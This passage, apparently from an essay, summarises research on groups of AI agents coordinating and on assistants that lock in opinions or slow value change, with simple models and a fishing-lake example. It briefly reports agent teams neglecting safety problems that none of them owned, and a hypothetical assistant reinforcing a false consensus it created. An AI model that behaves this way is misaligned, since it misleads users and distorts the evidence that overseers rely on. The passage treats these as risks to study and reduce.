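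Similar agents can also fail by all doing the same thing. In one test in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents could finish all their jobs only if at least six chose one resource and at least two chose another. Giving each agent in a group a different random number hardly changed total requests for the first resource. But it spread the choices better within groups, and nine of the 24 groups finished everything. The totals alone would not have shown this improvement.

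Having a lead agent helped in some of these settings. One that told the others which jobs were most valuable improved the use of the computing budget, but restricting food orders to a lead agent made almost no difference. *Aligning AI Teams* (Jones, 2026) found that agents in teams often neglected safety problems because none of them took responsibility. Group chats and mutual criticism didn't reliably help, but appointing a safety lead did. But a lead has power over other people's agents, so the users need to agree on what it may do.

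### Learning from opinions that the system has shaped

An assistant can make a state harder to leave by learning what people think now and repeating it back to them. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) models this with a group of people who are each trying to estimate some fact. Each person makes noisy observations and consults an AI system whose estimate is based on everyone's opinions. People treat that estimate as independent evidence even though it already reflects their own opinions, so they count those opinions twice and become more confident. The system then learns from their increased confidence, and the process repeats.

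Let n be the number of people, a the weight that the system gives each person's opinion, and b the weight that people give the system's. The group settles permanently on a false belief if

n × a × b > 1

In a group of 100 people, the result is 4 when both weights are 0.2, so errors reinforce themselves. It drops to 0.25 when both weights are 0.05, and the group eventually finds the truth. Errors reinforce themselves more easily in large groups, but the weight on each opinion may fall as a group grows.

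On the lake, the fact could be the number of fishers who want a limit. Suppose a system watches the boats, concludes that most fishers are happy with the empty lake, and tells them so. Fishers who want a limit may then keep quiet because they think they are in the minority. The system learns from their silence and becomes more confident. It has created the same kind of false belief that kept Saudi husbands from publicly supporting their wives' work.

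The evidence that this happens with real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues simulated 100 people with a language model, and the simulated people's opinions converged near one extreme on each of four topics. They also studied nearly 840,000 real conversations with ChatGPT. The range of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages narrowed over time among GPT-4 users but widened among GPT-3.5 users. On the main measure, the range turned downwards after all three model updates they could study. But when they followed individual users, only two of their six measures showed a statistically significant fall. They call the evidence preliminary because other changes around the same dates could explain it.

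Assistants could also hold back changes in people's values. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model people whose circumstances keep changing and whose assistants pull them towards their past values. In the long run, people's values lag behind their circumstances by

(v / w) × (1 + s / u)

Here v is how fast circumstances change, w is how quickly people learn from experience, s is the strength of the assistant's influence, and u is how quickly it updates its picture of the user. If s and u are equal, the assistant doubles the lag. If u is a fifth of s, the lag is six times as long as without an assistant. Users may not notice, because the assistant still agrees with them.

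The lag can become a collective problem if institutions follow public opinion. In one version of the model, institutions respond to people as quickly as people learn from experience. Society then changes at half the speed that outside forces alone would produce if there are no assistants, and at a third of that speed if there are assistants and s equals u. One person who stopped using an assistant would adapt faster but hardly affect the institutions, so users could be stuck in a slower society that none of them chose.

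The model assumes that some set of values suits each situation best, which is much more plausible for practical habits than for moral beliefs. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that assistants should reduce their influence when users' values fall behind. But an assistant would then have to know which values users ought to be moving towards, and a system that is confident about this could end up overriding people in a new way. It is safer for the assistant to update its picture of the user more often, because this doesn't require such a judgement.

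Personalised assistants don't necessarily avoid the problem. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for personalisation but acknowledges that serving people's current preferences too well may stop them from considering alternatives.

A system can reduce the risk by keeping track of its own influence. It should ask the fishers for their views before telling them what others think, and withhold its summary from a random group to compare their answers with everyone else's. It should also not treat a state it helped create as independent evidence that people endorse that state. This will become harder as more people rely on AI. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) questions whether we can still assume that there are people whose behaviour AI has not influenced. Older records, such as Sweden's 1955 vote, avoid that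 influence but may describe what people wanted in a world that has since changed.
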